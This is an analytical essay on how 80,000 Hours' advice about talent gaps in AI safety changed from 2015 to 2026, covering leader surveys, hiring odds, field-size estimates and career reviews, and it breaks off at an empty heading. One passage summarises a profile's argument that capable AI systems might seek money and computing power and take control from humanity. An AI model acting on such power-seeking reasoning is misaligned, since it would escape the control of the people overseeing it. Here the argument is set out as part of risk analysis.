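# How 80,000 Hours' advice on AI safety talent gaps changed, 2015 to 2026

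## The 2015 claim that talent was scarcer than money

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that studies which careers do the most good and advises people, mainly graduates between 20 and 40, on choosing one. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in 2011, and Todd ran it for years. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others as much as they can.

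People in the movement can help a cause through direct work, as researchers, officials or managers, or by earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. 80,000 Hours promoted earning to give heavily in its early years and played it down from around 2015, according to *80,000 Hours*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. When it compares careers, it allows for replaceability, the likelihood that somebody else would take a job if you turned it down. Your contribution is then only the difference between what you and that person would achieve. When it compares problems, it considers, among other things, neglectedness, which is how few people and how little money already go to a problem relative to its size.

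AI safety covers the technical, policy and supporting work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The field was tiny in 2015. Robert Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' director of research, later estimated that worldwide spending on it that year was $3 million. The organisation has told readers since 2015 what it thinks AI safety lacks most, and at first it said talent.

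### Todd's argument

In November 2015, Todd argued to the whole effective altruism movement that talent was scarcer than money, in the 80,000 Hours article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He thought effective altruists saw doing good mainly as moving money, and called this one of their more serious mistakes. The article has carried a warning to readers since 2019.

Todd's definition is narrower than the title suggests, because it applies to one particular talent at a time. A cause is short of a talent, in his sense, when hiring one more person who has it would bring "much more progress than adding funding equal to that person's salary". For economists, he put this in terms of elasticities, saying that output responds much more to extra talent of that kind than to the extra money needed to buy it at market rates. Money can still buy some progress in such a cause,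 but employers must pay unusually high salaries or wait years while people train. Conversely, a cause has a funding gap when more money is its greatest need. The EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the difference with two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million and has had to turn away good people because it could not pay them.

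Because this definition is specific to X, a cause can badly need one kind of person and have no use for another. The definition does not imply that a cause needs more people in general.

Todd thought the movement had missed this because of its history. Effective altruism began with people asking how to spend money well, and its most successful organisation, GiveWell, recommends charities to donors. People who joined by that route looked for funding gaps, "and so funding gaps are what have been found". Todd doubted that the founders would have ended up with the same list of causes if they had asked which job a talented young person should take. He suggested that a capable person might achieve a lot, and a donor rather little, in foreign policy, scientific research, for-profit companies and better government. For example, someone could join the foreign service to work on relations between America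 and China, which are hard to improve through donations.

He also thought the imbalance would grow over the following two to five years. Many people who were earning to give had only just started high-paying careers, and Todd estimated that their donations would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker set up by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, was giving away several tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give $8 billion. At a 5% return, that sum earns $400 million a year, so Open Philanthropy would have to spend well over $400 million a year to start reducing it. Todd saw nothing comparable that would increase the number of people able to use the money.

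Todd therefore wanted fewer people to earn to give. A recent forum post had argued that 50–80% of the movement should do so in the long run, based mostly on the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs a couple of staff and can absorb millions in donations. Todd made the good point that GiveWell had picked that charity because money was its bottleneck. If the example were GiveWell itself, or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the same reasoning would imply that most people should do direct work. He still recommended earning to give to people with a really good fit for something like quantitative trading, people very unsure which cause to back, and people already part-way along the path and doing well.

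The article qualifies its claim more than its reputation suggests. Todd addressed it only to people who believed they could do substantially more good than by giving cash to the world's poorest, since cash transfers could absorb huge sums. He made an exception for factory farming, where vegan advocacy charities had plenty of eager volunteers and no money to hire them. He conceded that only a fraction of people can fill any given talent gap, whereas anyone can fill a funding gap. Filling a talent gap is also harder to demonstrate, he granted, because a donor can fund a malaria programme, measure the result and fund more of it, but nobody can test a career that way.

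### The AI safety example

Todd described AI safety as one of five causes already shorter of talent than of money. The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had raised large academic grants and might not fill all the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed. Todd knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought the pool of talent was too small. He argued that raising salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the work. Some funders instead doubted whether the research could make progress at all, and needed somebody to show them that it could.

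Todd went further in a footnote that he marked as especially uncertain. He considered paying ordinary computer scientists who do not care about existential risk to study the dangers of AI. The funder can hardly tell from day to day whether the work is going well, the questions are vague, and the researchers may not be able to guess which lines of inquiry matter most to the funder. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Todd concluded that in practice only people who cared deeply about the subject were worth hiring, however talented the others might be. Once a donor has funded everyone who shares the goal, the donor must either give up on work that is hard to monitor or pay far more for it. If he was right, the shortage was of people with both skill and trusted motivation. That is a much smaller pool than "talent", and a surge of applications would not necessarily enlarge it.

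The records of the Musk grants partly support him. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 applicants had competed and that 37 teams would share about $7 million. The round's original budget was about $6 million. After reading the bids, Open Philanthropy decided that this sum would leave promising proposals unfunded, and it added $1,186,000, enough to cover every project the panel had judged strongest. Money was therefore the constraint for a few months, but a little over a million dollars removed it, roughly as one would expect if strong researchers were scarcer than money. Open Philanthropy also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's summary had implied.

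But other details in the same account fit Todd's story less well. The organisers had told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the modest sums on offer had helped deter some strong proposals from leading institutions, so more money, offered differently, might have attracted more talent. The 300 applicants were also a lot for a subject thought to interest few people, even if many of them proposed work in law or economics.

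### Asking the leaders

Todd had suggested measuring the balance by asking leaders how they would trade donations against hires. 80,000 Hours did this on a larger scale for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). It surveyed 38 people, mostly at a leaders' meeting in Oakland in August 2017. The respondents covered 17 organisations and included a few unaffiliated researchers and donors. Three worked at 80,000 Hours.

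The leaders rated their organisations 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint, on a scale from 0 to 4. They guessed that doubling their funding for three years would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let them do 49% more. Those two percentages are averages that give big organisations more weight. The unweighted medians, from 18 answers, are 28% and 40%, which is a smaller gap.

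Survey respondents also named the skills they wanted, both for their own organisation and for the movement as a whole. Good judgement about what is true and important came top with 41 mentions, followed by generalist research and management with 33 each, and government and policy expertise with 29. Machine learning and AI technical expertise got 23, level with operations. That is lower than one would expect if the talent gap were a shortage of AI researchers, partly because of who was surveyed. Eight respondents in total came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, AI Impacts and DeepMind, and none came from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The survey therefore provides decent evidence about effective altruist organisations but little about AI safety.

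People remembered the survey's dollar figures. The survey asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and say how much money today would exactly make up for that person not having been available "for you or anyone to hire for a further 3 years".

| Money needed to offset losing one recent hire for three years | Mean, weighted by organisation size | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
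| Senior hire | $12.8m ($4.1m without one outlier) | $7.6m ($3.6m without it) | $1.0m |
| Junior hire | $1.8m | $1.2m | $0.25m |

The junior median of $250,000, spread over three years, is about $83,000 a year, so someone choosing between that job and earning to give would have to donate that much every year to match it. However, the leaders were valuing the hire in money available immediately, and the median organisation valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. At that rate, three equal yearly gifts starting immediately would have to be about $94,000 each. Very few graduates can give that much, so even the median supports direct work for someone who can get the job and do it as well as the recent hire did.

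The mean answer for a junior hire was $1.2 million over three years, or $400,000 a year, nearly five times the median of the same answers. If a junior hire is worth that much, earning to give looks pointless for almost everyone outside finance or a successful start-up. About a third of respondents valued a junior hire above $500,000, and the highest of these answers pulled the mean far above the typical one. 80,000 Hours denied that a few answers had skewed the results, pointing out that many were high. That was true, but a single answer raised the senior mean from $3.6 million to $7.6 million. The median was the safer figure for readers choosing a career.

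80,000 Hours acknowledged other weaknesses. Many leaders had answered quickly and intuitively, and several had got one of the trickier questions backwards. It also noted that a recent hire has already been vetted and partly trained, so the figures overstate the value of one more applicant. Many readers missed this distinction between hires and applicants, which became central to the 2018 correction.

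Leaders' comments suggest several reasons why organisations that valued good people so highly didn't simply pay more. One leader guessed that a 50% rise in salaries would boost hiring by about 10% and raise total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need the same rise. Another said that qualified candidates "just don't really exist". A third put the bottleneck in "coming to trust and train people rather than a shortage of people". This third comment describes a limit on absorption capacity, meaning how many newcomers organisations can hire, train and manage in a given time. Sending more candidates doesn't increase that capacity, so a different remedy is needed. One respondent, asked how 80,000 Hours could help them find talent or funding, wrote that they weren't hiring much at the time.

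Todd's forecast that donations would grow tenfold in a couple of years had meanwhile begun to look too optimistic. In a separate poll, updated in 2017, 22 donors who were earning to give were donating a total of $11.1 million a year and expected to reach $38.7 million in five years, an increase of about three and a half times. The poll is not conclusive, because it covered only people likely to support charities that build the movement. Still, 80,000 Hours warned that those charities could run short of money within five years unless they found new donors.

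### How it reached people interested in AI

Most readers encountered the talent gap as career advice, increasingly about AI, rather than as a claim about elasticities. In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* announced a new profile of the problem, described it as mostly neglected, with well under $10 million a year in funding, and named research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics as the main opportunity. By 2017, Wiblin was writing in the profile that there was "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers" and that the problem was "primarily talent constrained". He estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked on it directly.

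Wiblin's claim that talent was scarcer than money should be read in light of how small the field was. Spending was expected to be $9 million in 2017, so one or two rich donors could fund every credible researcher and have money left over. He said research suited people who could finish a PhD at a top-20 programme in computer science or a similarly quantitative subject. For everyone else he suggested management, operations and communications, which he said made up around half the staff even at a research organisation. He still considered earning to give a reasonable fallback.

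The first episode of the organisation's podcast, in June 2017, put the message most strongly in its title, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. Wiblin (2017) interviewed Brundage, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, about careers in AI policy and strategy. The conversation was much more measured than the title. Wiblin said that he often met very smart people who wanted to do this work, and that "there aren't that many groups that are hiring for these roles". Brundage described policy jobs at the leading AI labs as "pretty competitive". Asked whether there was a vacancy he wished somebody would fill, he named one, a policy research post at DeepMind.

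Because there were few jobs, Brundage advised people to search widely, take related work and wait for the field to grow. He had some reason to expect growth. He recalled that about three years earlier, graduate students had stayed out of technical AI safety because they doubted there would be jobs, and by 2017 universities were advertising postdoctoral positions and top labs were hiring. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, his written companion to the episode, called the subject just as important as the technical research and more neglected. Yet his "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing serious long-term work has only eight entries.

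"Desperate need" and "few vacancies" can both be true, because the world may badly need answers to a question that hardly anyone is paid to work on. Wiblin suggested that the field would suit somebody who could set their own direction and attract their own funding. But a listener who took the title as news about the job market would, understandably, have come away with the wrong idea.

Some people in the movement were already uneasy about this. In February, Raemon (2017) asked in *What Should the Average EA Do About AI Alignment?* what to tell people who were convinced that AI was probably the most important problem but unsure whether they had the talent to contribute. Later that year Carrick Flynn, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, addressed the question for AI policy in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He wrote that much of the concrete policy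 work could not start until a handful of people had sorted out the basic strategic questions, and that until then a large majority of those interested, "even extremely talented people", would struggle to contribute directly. He advised them to build their abilities, get into influential positions and be ready for when the work opened up.

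## The 2018 correction: specific skills, not more people

By early 2018, people in effective altruism were arguing over whether the movement was short of talent or money. That May, the forum post *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* considered the question separately for each cause. Its author guessed that AI safety needed about 50 more people and hardly any more money. Work on global poverty needed only about 10 more people from the movement but was short of about $86 million, equivalent to 1,720 people giving $50,000 each. The author wasn't very sure of these numbers, and was least sure of the one for AI.

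Todd agreed in the comments that each cause has different needs, and that it was often clearer to name the type of talent, such as deep expertise in machine learning for AI safety. But he also explained that when 80,000 Hours called the landscape talent-constrained, it typically meant that, given the causes it favoured, people who shared the movement's aims could generally do more good through direct work than by earning to give, which he still believed. The correction he published six months later made the same two points, about naming the type of talent and about direct work.

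### What a recent hire is worth

80,000 Hours surveyed effective altruism leaders again in June 2018 and published the results that October in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The 37 respondents rated their organisations 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint, both 0.3 higher than in 2017. Operations was the skill they wanted most, with 41 mentions, up from 23 the year before. Mentions of machine learning and AI expertise rose from 23 to 30. Nobody thought the movement as a whole needed more people who were extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism, and 80,000 Hours concluded that it lacked specific skills.

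The leaders again put very high values on their recent hires, typically several hundred thousand dollars for a junior hire and over a million for a senior one. Forum readers found this hard to believe, and 80,000 Hours set out the readers' objections that October in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018). The organisations weren't hiring many people, perhaps 30 to 50 between them over the preceding year, and they sometimes turned away candidates who looked qualified.

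The main answer built on the 2017 caveat that a recent hire is worth more than a new applicant. Senior staff would have to spend a lot of time finding and training the next person, who might not work out. A manager could therefore consistently refuse to give up a recent hire for $1 million and decide not to advertise another post. The staff member who wrote the question conceded in the comments that its framing was probably a mistake.

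A later 80,000 Hours recap, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, added other possible explanations. One was that the leaders were wrong, which 80,000 Hours thought pretty likely. Another was that some organisations could raise money whenever they wanted. Such an organisation has little use for another donation, so it will ask for a huge sum to part with anybody. Donors can give to someone else instead.

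The recap also showed how small differences between candidates can become large ones. Suppose each hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Someone whose work is worth $150,000 adds $50,000, while someone whose work is worth $110,000 adds only $10,000. A 36% difference in the value of their work becomes a fivefold difference after subtracting the manager's time. This would explain why organisations value their current staff so highly yet still reject good applicants. 80,000 Hours could not say how much each explanation contributed, and it advised readers not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career. In a comment on the forum copy of the recap, one reader asked why 80,000 Hours didn't just drop a question that had needed so much clarifying.

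I think the most damaging objection came from a forum commenter who went back to replaceability.

Suppose the best candidate for a job would produce $500,000 of value a year and the runner-up $400,000. If the runner-up then does something else nearly as useful, the best candidate's application was worth close to $500,000 to the world, as people in the movement had tended to assume. If the runner-up stays unemployed or keeps an ordinary job, it was worth little more than the $100,000 difference. The commenter now thought the second outcome more likely than not. On this reasoning, the survey could overstate several times over the value of one more applicant, which is the figure someone choosing a career needs.

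### Todd's November article

Todd stopped endorsing the general phrase "talent gaps" in November 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*. He wrote that confusion about the phrase had been growing since 2015 and that 80,000 Hours was partly to blame.

Todd mainly argued that fields rarely lack talent in general, but have skill bottlenecks, which are shortages of people with one specific set of skills and knowledge. The more specific the requirement, the fewer people meet it and the longer the post stays empty. So a gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help, though many readers had taken it to mean that the field needed them. He also disliked the implication that anyone who failed to get a job must lack talent.

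For AI, he named four kinds of people in short supply:

- machine learning researchers who understand AI safety, especially those able to do work that defines the field
- operations staff who understand the issues, especially those able to run an academic institute or a nonprofit of under 50 people
- strategy and policy researchers capable of "disentanglement research", which means working out what the important questions are in a field that has no agreed methods yet
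- people with the expertise and standing to hold influential government positions, who also know and care about the problem.

Three of the four descriptions combine a skill with an understanding of AI's long-term risks or a commitment to reducing them. Todd had put a similar idea in a footnote in 2015 and now moved it into the main text. The list is also daunting for a new graduate, who is unlikely to be ready to run an institute or hold an influential government post.

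Todd then calculated the odds of being hired. A typical hiring round accepts 1–10% of applicants. An organisation three times as keen to hire would accept 3–30%, so it would still reject at least 70%. If applications were independent, someone with a 30% chance each time would need two for a roughly even chance of an offer, and someone with a 3% chance would need 23. In practice the odds can be worse, because a person who lacks what one employer wants may well lack what the next one wants too.

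He suggested that organisations publish their ratios of applicants to hires. A commenter on the forum copy of *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* replied that these would mislead people, since Walmart in Washington, DC accepts about 2.6% of applicants. The objection is fair, because an applicant's chances depend on how they compare with the other applicants as well as on how many there are.

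Todd argued that employers couldn't simply pay more, because many of the people they wanted weren't motivated mainly by money. He also used an example to quantify a complaint leaders had made in 2017, that they would have to give existing staff the same rise. If an organisation has ten equally paid employees and raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh, the rise for the first ten costs a whole extra salary, so the new person effectively costs about double. He still thought organisations short of people for a particular role should seriously consider paying more for it.

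Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported being short of neither money nor skills. Todd suggested that limited management capacity or uncertainty about what to do next might be holding them back.

Finally, he warned that shortages could end quickly. Some jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had recently drawn so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart. Employers also tend to describe what they need over the next year or so, while someone building skills is planning for the next 5 to 20 years.

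### How quickly the operations shortage eased

Operations, the work of keeping an organisation running, is a rough test of that warning. In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article calling operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism. It also made two podcast episodes about it. In the survey that June, leaders ranked operations first among their own organisations' needs and second among the movement's.

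*A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer agent18, compares the results of successive leaders' surveys. In 2019, operations still ranked second among the organisations' own needs, but it had dropped out of the top seven for the movement as a whole. The essay also describes a November 2018 hiring round at the Effective Altruism Foundation, which received 66 applications within two weeks for two jobs, one in operations and one in research.

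This suggests that the shortage of operations staff eased within about a year, at least at the junior level. The evidence is weak, because leaders could pick only six skills each, so operations may have slipped because other needs grew, and the 66 applicants weren't all applying for the operations job. In November 2018, Todd also still listed people who could run a small nonprofit among the scarcest in AI. But anyone who read the March article and spent two years retraining for a junior post probably faced a much more crowded job market when they finished.

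### Twenty applications

In February 2019, a pseudonymous forum member published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The member had applied for 20 positions in a year and received no offers, despite a strong CV that included eight peer-reviewed publications and a rank of 16th among about 6,000 German medical students.

The hours listed for each position add up to 298, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. Applying to the Future of Humanity Institute's research scholars programme took 50 hours and ended in rejection after the second work test. A biosecurity grant application to Open Philanthropy took 40 hours. Two other applications, which both ended in a trial, took 32 hours each. Employers paid for some of the time in four of the 20 cases. To the author, all this seemed to convey the message "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people", a summary the author admitted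 was a caricature.

Others replied with their own figures. One spent at least 101 hours on specific applications in 2018 and won a place on the same research scholars programme. They said they could afford the search only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents to fall back on. Another spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, received about $1,500 for them, and found a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Someone else noted that scientists looking for professorships may send 50 applications, so long searches aren't unique to effective altruism.

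One applicant's experience is weak evidence of the success rate. The applicant dropped out of three of the 20 hiring processes. If each of the other 17 had offered a 5% chance of success, all 17 would fail 42% of the time, and even at 10% this would happen 17% of the time. So this run of rejections is roughly what one would expect from Todd's figures, and people who got jobs quickly had less reason to write about it. The case is also weak evidence about AI safety in particular, because none of the 20 jobs was in machine learning research.

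The account does show that a capable, well-informed person could follow the movement's advice closely and still badly misjudge the competition. The author wrote that, had they known the odds, they would have chosen applications more carefully and looked at other careers sooner. Several acquaintances with similar records had each made at least five applications without success.

The post drew a lot of attention, and others offered rival diagnoses. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a forum essay from that March, argued that the movement had too few people to assess candidates and projects. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to the top of the 2018 survey, warning that the page might mislead anyone who didn't also read Todd's clarifications. A writer who was about to join the staff admitted on the forum that the November article had come only after the confusion was widespread, and hadn't helped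 as much as 80,000 Hours might have hoped.

### From skills to management

Todd was still trying to retire the phrase two years later. In Koehler, Todd and colleagues' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), a podcast conversation, he divided the movement's history into three stages. Around 2012 it needed money, and 80,000 Hours paid salaries of about £15,000. Once Open Philanthropy and other large donors arrived, it needed capable people, including junior ones. By 2020 it needed specialists and organisations able to find, train and manage newcomers. Todd thought a new graduate without particular skills might find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016. He contrasted the movement with Teach For America, which places large numbers of graduates in schools, and said effective altruism had nothing that could take in and train a thousand people.

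Todd's example of a real skill bottleneck was AI safety research. He said DeepMind, OpenAI and some nonprofits had money to spare, and anyone good enough could usually get a job. He repeated his arithmetic with narrower figures, saying that in a field short of skills, an applicant's chance might be 6% instead of 2%.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 search for research analysts drew more than a hundred applicants who had very strong CVs and seemed to share its aims. According to Todd, it gave trials to 12 people and hired five. Many readers took this to mean that Open Philanthropy no longer lacked talent. Todd replied that it could easily have afforded a sixth hire, so it must still be short of people who could do the job well without much training. But he admitted that he didn't know its reasons for stopping at five, and a foundation with too few managers would have done the same. agent18 noted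 that Open Philanthropy itself had blamed its limited capacity to use the available talent.

Koehler suggested that a shortage of managers is itself a shortage of skilled people, and Todd agreed, but said it was a very particular type. This is consistent with the theory of a talent gap, but the distinction matters to readers because, if managers are scarce, another keen graduate adds to the number of people waiting for jobs.

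Todd described 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021) as an extremely rough update. In it, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, up from around $10 billion in 2015, and that the movement had about 7,400 active members. Money had grown faster than people, as he had forecast in 2015. The scarcest people were those who could think of large projects, run them, or judge which ones to fund. Todd said he would typically prefer one more person who fitted such a role well over an extra $3 million a year in donations, and often over $10 million.

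For supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations specialists, Todd's figure was $400,000 to $4 million a year. But there were few of these jobs, because only people in leadership positions could create them. Todd counted about 40 on the 80,000 Hours job board over two months, which implies about 240 a year across all its top problem areas. He guessed that about 1,000 people early in their careers wanted one. At 240 jobs a year, it would take more than four years to place them all, even if nobody else started looking.

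The $46 billion did not last, because about $16.5 billion of it was expected to come from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Todd had warned that its value could easily fall by 80%. The job figures didn't depend on FTX, and they are the more useful part of the update for someone planning a career.

### Whether the advice changed

Todd presented the 2018 article as a clarification, and for people with the right skills the advice did not change. He still told anyone who was a good fit for a bottleneck to make filling it their first priority, and he rarely thought they should put earning to give first. He said the more precise idea of skill constraints was a big part of the reasoning behind the advice 80,000 Hours was already giving.

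In 2020 agent18 argued that the message had hardly changed. 80,000 Hours' pages still listed researchers, operations staff and managers as scarce in many fields, and in AI the list seemed to cover everything except earning to give. Evidence from hiring rounds, such as Open Philanthropy's, suggested otherwise. 80,000 Hours replied that the number of applicants is weak evidence, because the successful ones may be much better than the rest. It also said that hundreds of people could take jobs in government and academia without the movement raising more money.

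The two sides were partly using different definitions. For agent18, an organisation was talent-constrained if it was actively hiring and couldn't find skilled people. In the 2018 article, Todd gave a definition that 80,000 Hours sometimes used, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if a person who could get a job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. An employer with a hundred excellent applicants fails the first test and can easily pass the second. agent18 later added a note disowning the essay, on the grounds that what it meant by the term "was all over the place". The same could be said of the wider debate, and people were still having it in July 2025, when a forum post asked *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*

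The critic was right about the pages but slightly overstated the criticism of the advice. In 2018 Todd told readers to test their fit on a small scale, keep a good backup plan and, probably, not quit their jobs. He recommended that people whose abilities didn't match the current shortages earn to give or build useful skills and credentials. He also pointed them towards government, academia and companies, which could take on far more people than the movement's own nonprofits. Little of this was in the 2015 article, and it matters to most readers because they don't match any of the four AI profiles.

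Readers couldn't easily tell which group they were in, which was a harder problem. A phrase like "able to do field-defining work" doesn't help a 22-year-old decide whether to apply. Todd knew this, and worried about both discouraging people who underrated themselves and misleading those who didn't. He advised people to apply and see. That is sensible for one person, but when thousands do it, employers have even more candidates to assess.

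## From top-ranked problem to main focus: the AI profile, career reviews and the 2025 shift to AGI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. That year, an artificial neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. The ranking depends on how much harm AI could do, how few people are trying to prevent it, and whether their work can help. It doesn't depend on a talent gap, so the 2018 correction didn't change it. For nine years 80,000 Hours also produced new advice on many other problems, but in March 2025 it announced that it would mostly stop.

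### From a risk to a career

80,000 Hours makes its case for each problem in a profile, which also suggests careers. In August 2022, Benjamin Hilton wrote a new AI profile, the longest the organisation had published. He guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. Some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%, and he was open to either being right. In 2020, people spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI and billions on making AI more capable. He thought the problem was moderately solvable, but was highly uncertain about this too.

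These judgements roughly multiply. Each bit of progress is worth more when the possible harm is greater, and in a small field the most useful work probably hasn't been done yet. But if nobody can make progress, an extra researcher achieves nothing, however large and neglected the problem.

In July 2025, Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* replaced Hilton's profile. Fenwick and Qureshi argue that companies will probably build very capable AI systems with long-term goals, because these would be extremely valuable. In their view, developers can't reliably control which goals a system ends up with, and since more money and computing power would help with almost any goal, the system may try to acquire them. A large number of such systems could eventually take control from humanity. Companies might still release dangerous systems because of competition or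 because the systems had looked safe in testing. They also argue that few people work on the problem and that there are promising ways to reduce it.

The risk estimates in the profile vary widely. Joe Carlsmith, whose report supplied much of the argument, asked reviewers in 2021 how likely a catastrophe of this kind was by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, gave a median of 0.3%, which rose to 1% after they discussed it as a team. 80,000 Hours replies that even a 1% chance of extinction deserves a lot of work. This is a convincing argument about how much effort the world should make, but it is less helpful to one person choosing between causes, because the expected harm at 1% is a tenth of what it is at 10%, and another problem might then be a better choice.

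There is less evidence that work on AI safety can help. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Most also thought that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, was harder than other problems in AI.

### How many people work on it

In 2017, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working directly on AI risk. Later figures are much higher, but they cover different groups of people, so they don't reliably show how fast the field grew.

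| When | Estimate | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 300 (90% interval 100 to 1,500) | People working directly on existential risk from AI |
| January 2023 | 400 (90% interval 200 to 1,000) | The same group, in full-time equivalents |
| 2025 | 1,100 | Staff of organisations that describe their work as AI safety |
| Current profile | "a few thousand" | People working on any of the major risks from AI |

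Hilton spent three or four hours producing his figure of 300, using AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. When a forum reader asked how so few people could be working on AI safety after it had spent most of a decade at the top of the movement's agenda, Hilton explained that he had left out people still training for the work and people like himself who wrote about it. He also said mentors were scarce because the field had barely existed ten years earlier and had very few senior people to help others enter it.

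Hilton (2023) spent about two days on the next version, which he set out in detail in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* He made three estimates. The first used the staff lists in AI Watch and gave an average of 196 people in technical research and 151 in governance and strategy. The second adapted a calculation by Gavin Leech that included some academics, and gave 580 and 100. The third adjusted a count by Stephen McAleese and gave 267 and 81. Hilton combined them with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one high figure. This gave about 312 people in technical research and 107 in governance and strategy, which he rounded to 400 people, three quarters of them technical.

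Hilton warned that the increase from 300 to 400 came from better estimation and didn't show that the field had grown. He also estimated that around 800 more people (interval 2 to 2,357) worked in complementary roles. Including them would have tripled his total.

This makes "a few thousand" hard to compare with 400. The current profile starts from the 2025 count of 1,100, which 80,000 Hours considers too low because it leaves out organisations that don't call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours then gives its own larger figure without showing a calculation, and notes that some of the people included work on risks other than power-seeking AI. The 1,100 is a better guide to growth because the same analyst counted 400 in 2022, but the newer count covers more organisations, and the analyst partly guessed their sizes from their websites, staff LinkedIn profiles and published work. The field has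 clearly grown a lot since 2022, and perhaps nearly tripled, but the evidence doesn't support a tenfold increase.

### Is the field still neglected?

Growth in the field should weaken the argument from neglectedness. If each doubling of the field brings the same amount of progress, what one more person achieves is inversely proportional to the number already there. If the field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, an extra person in 2025 would achieve 36% as much as one in 2022. At 3,000 people, the figure would be 13%.

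This is only a rough guide. If newcomers used to have nobody to learn from, a field with more senior people may get more out of each newcomer. 80,000 Hours also expects dangerous systems to arrive sooner than it used to, which makes work done now more valuable. But a field of several thousand people is less neglected than one of 400, and 80,000 Hours' argument now depends more on the size and urgency of the risk.

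80,000 Hours' current page *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* defends the claim by pointing out that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and that the World Health Organization has over 8,000. A field the size of one charity looks small next to a risk of extinction, but the comparison doesn't show how many more people the field could use. In 2023, a reader of Hilton's post asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese answered in October 2025 that a few thousand seemed the minimum, judging by the resources that had gone into similar problems in the past. If 80,000 Hours' own estimate is right, the field may have just reached that minimum.

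The total also covers AI risks with very different numbers of people working on them. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but only tens on many of the other risks. Someone who accepts the argument from neglectedness should therefore consider which part of the field they would be joining. Todd made much the same point about skills in 2018.

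### The recommended careers

The range of careers that 80,000 Hours recommends has widened a great deal. Wiblin's 2017 profile concentrated on research and the jobs that support it. In late 2019, only two of 80,000 Hours' nine priority paths were directly about AI safety, and its staff expected AI to take up less of their output over the next few years. Hilton's 2022 profile recommended technical, strategy and policy research, and listed operations, journalism and earning to give among the supporting roles.

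By September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine career reviews under AI. Two cover the familiar paths of technical research and of governance and policy. The others cover AI security (protecting AI systems and data from theft and tampering), fieldbuilding (growing the field by bringing in and supporting new people), hardware, China, grantmaking, advocacy, and research into the largest strategic questions. The site still lists operations and earning to give among its other top paths.

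The current profile suggests 14 ways to help, from forecasting to working as an executive assistant, a much broader range than the four AI skill profiles Todd named in 2018. 80,000 Hours also tells readers that they don't need a technical background, which is true of many of these jobs. But the list leaves out how many people apply for each kind of job and how good the successful applicants are, whereas Todd had given readers rough odds. A reader told that a problem is neglected and that many kinds of people can help could easily conclude that employers are short of applicants, which is the mistake Todd was trying to correct.

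The profile refers people who might be a good fit to the organisation's free advisers, who can give a more personal answer. But advice is in short supply. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advising and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications.

### The March 2025 announcement

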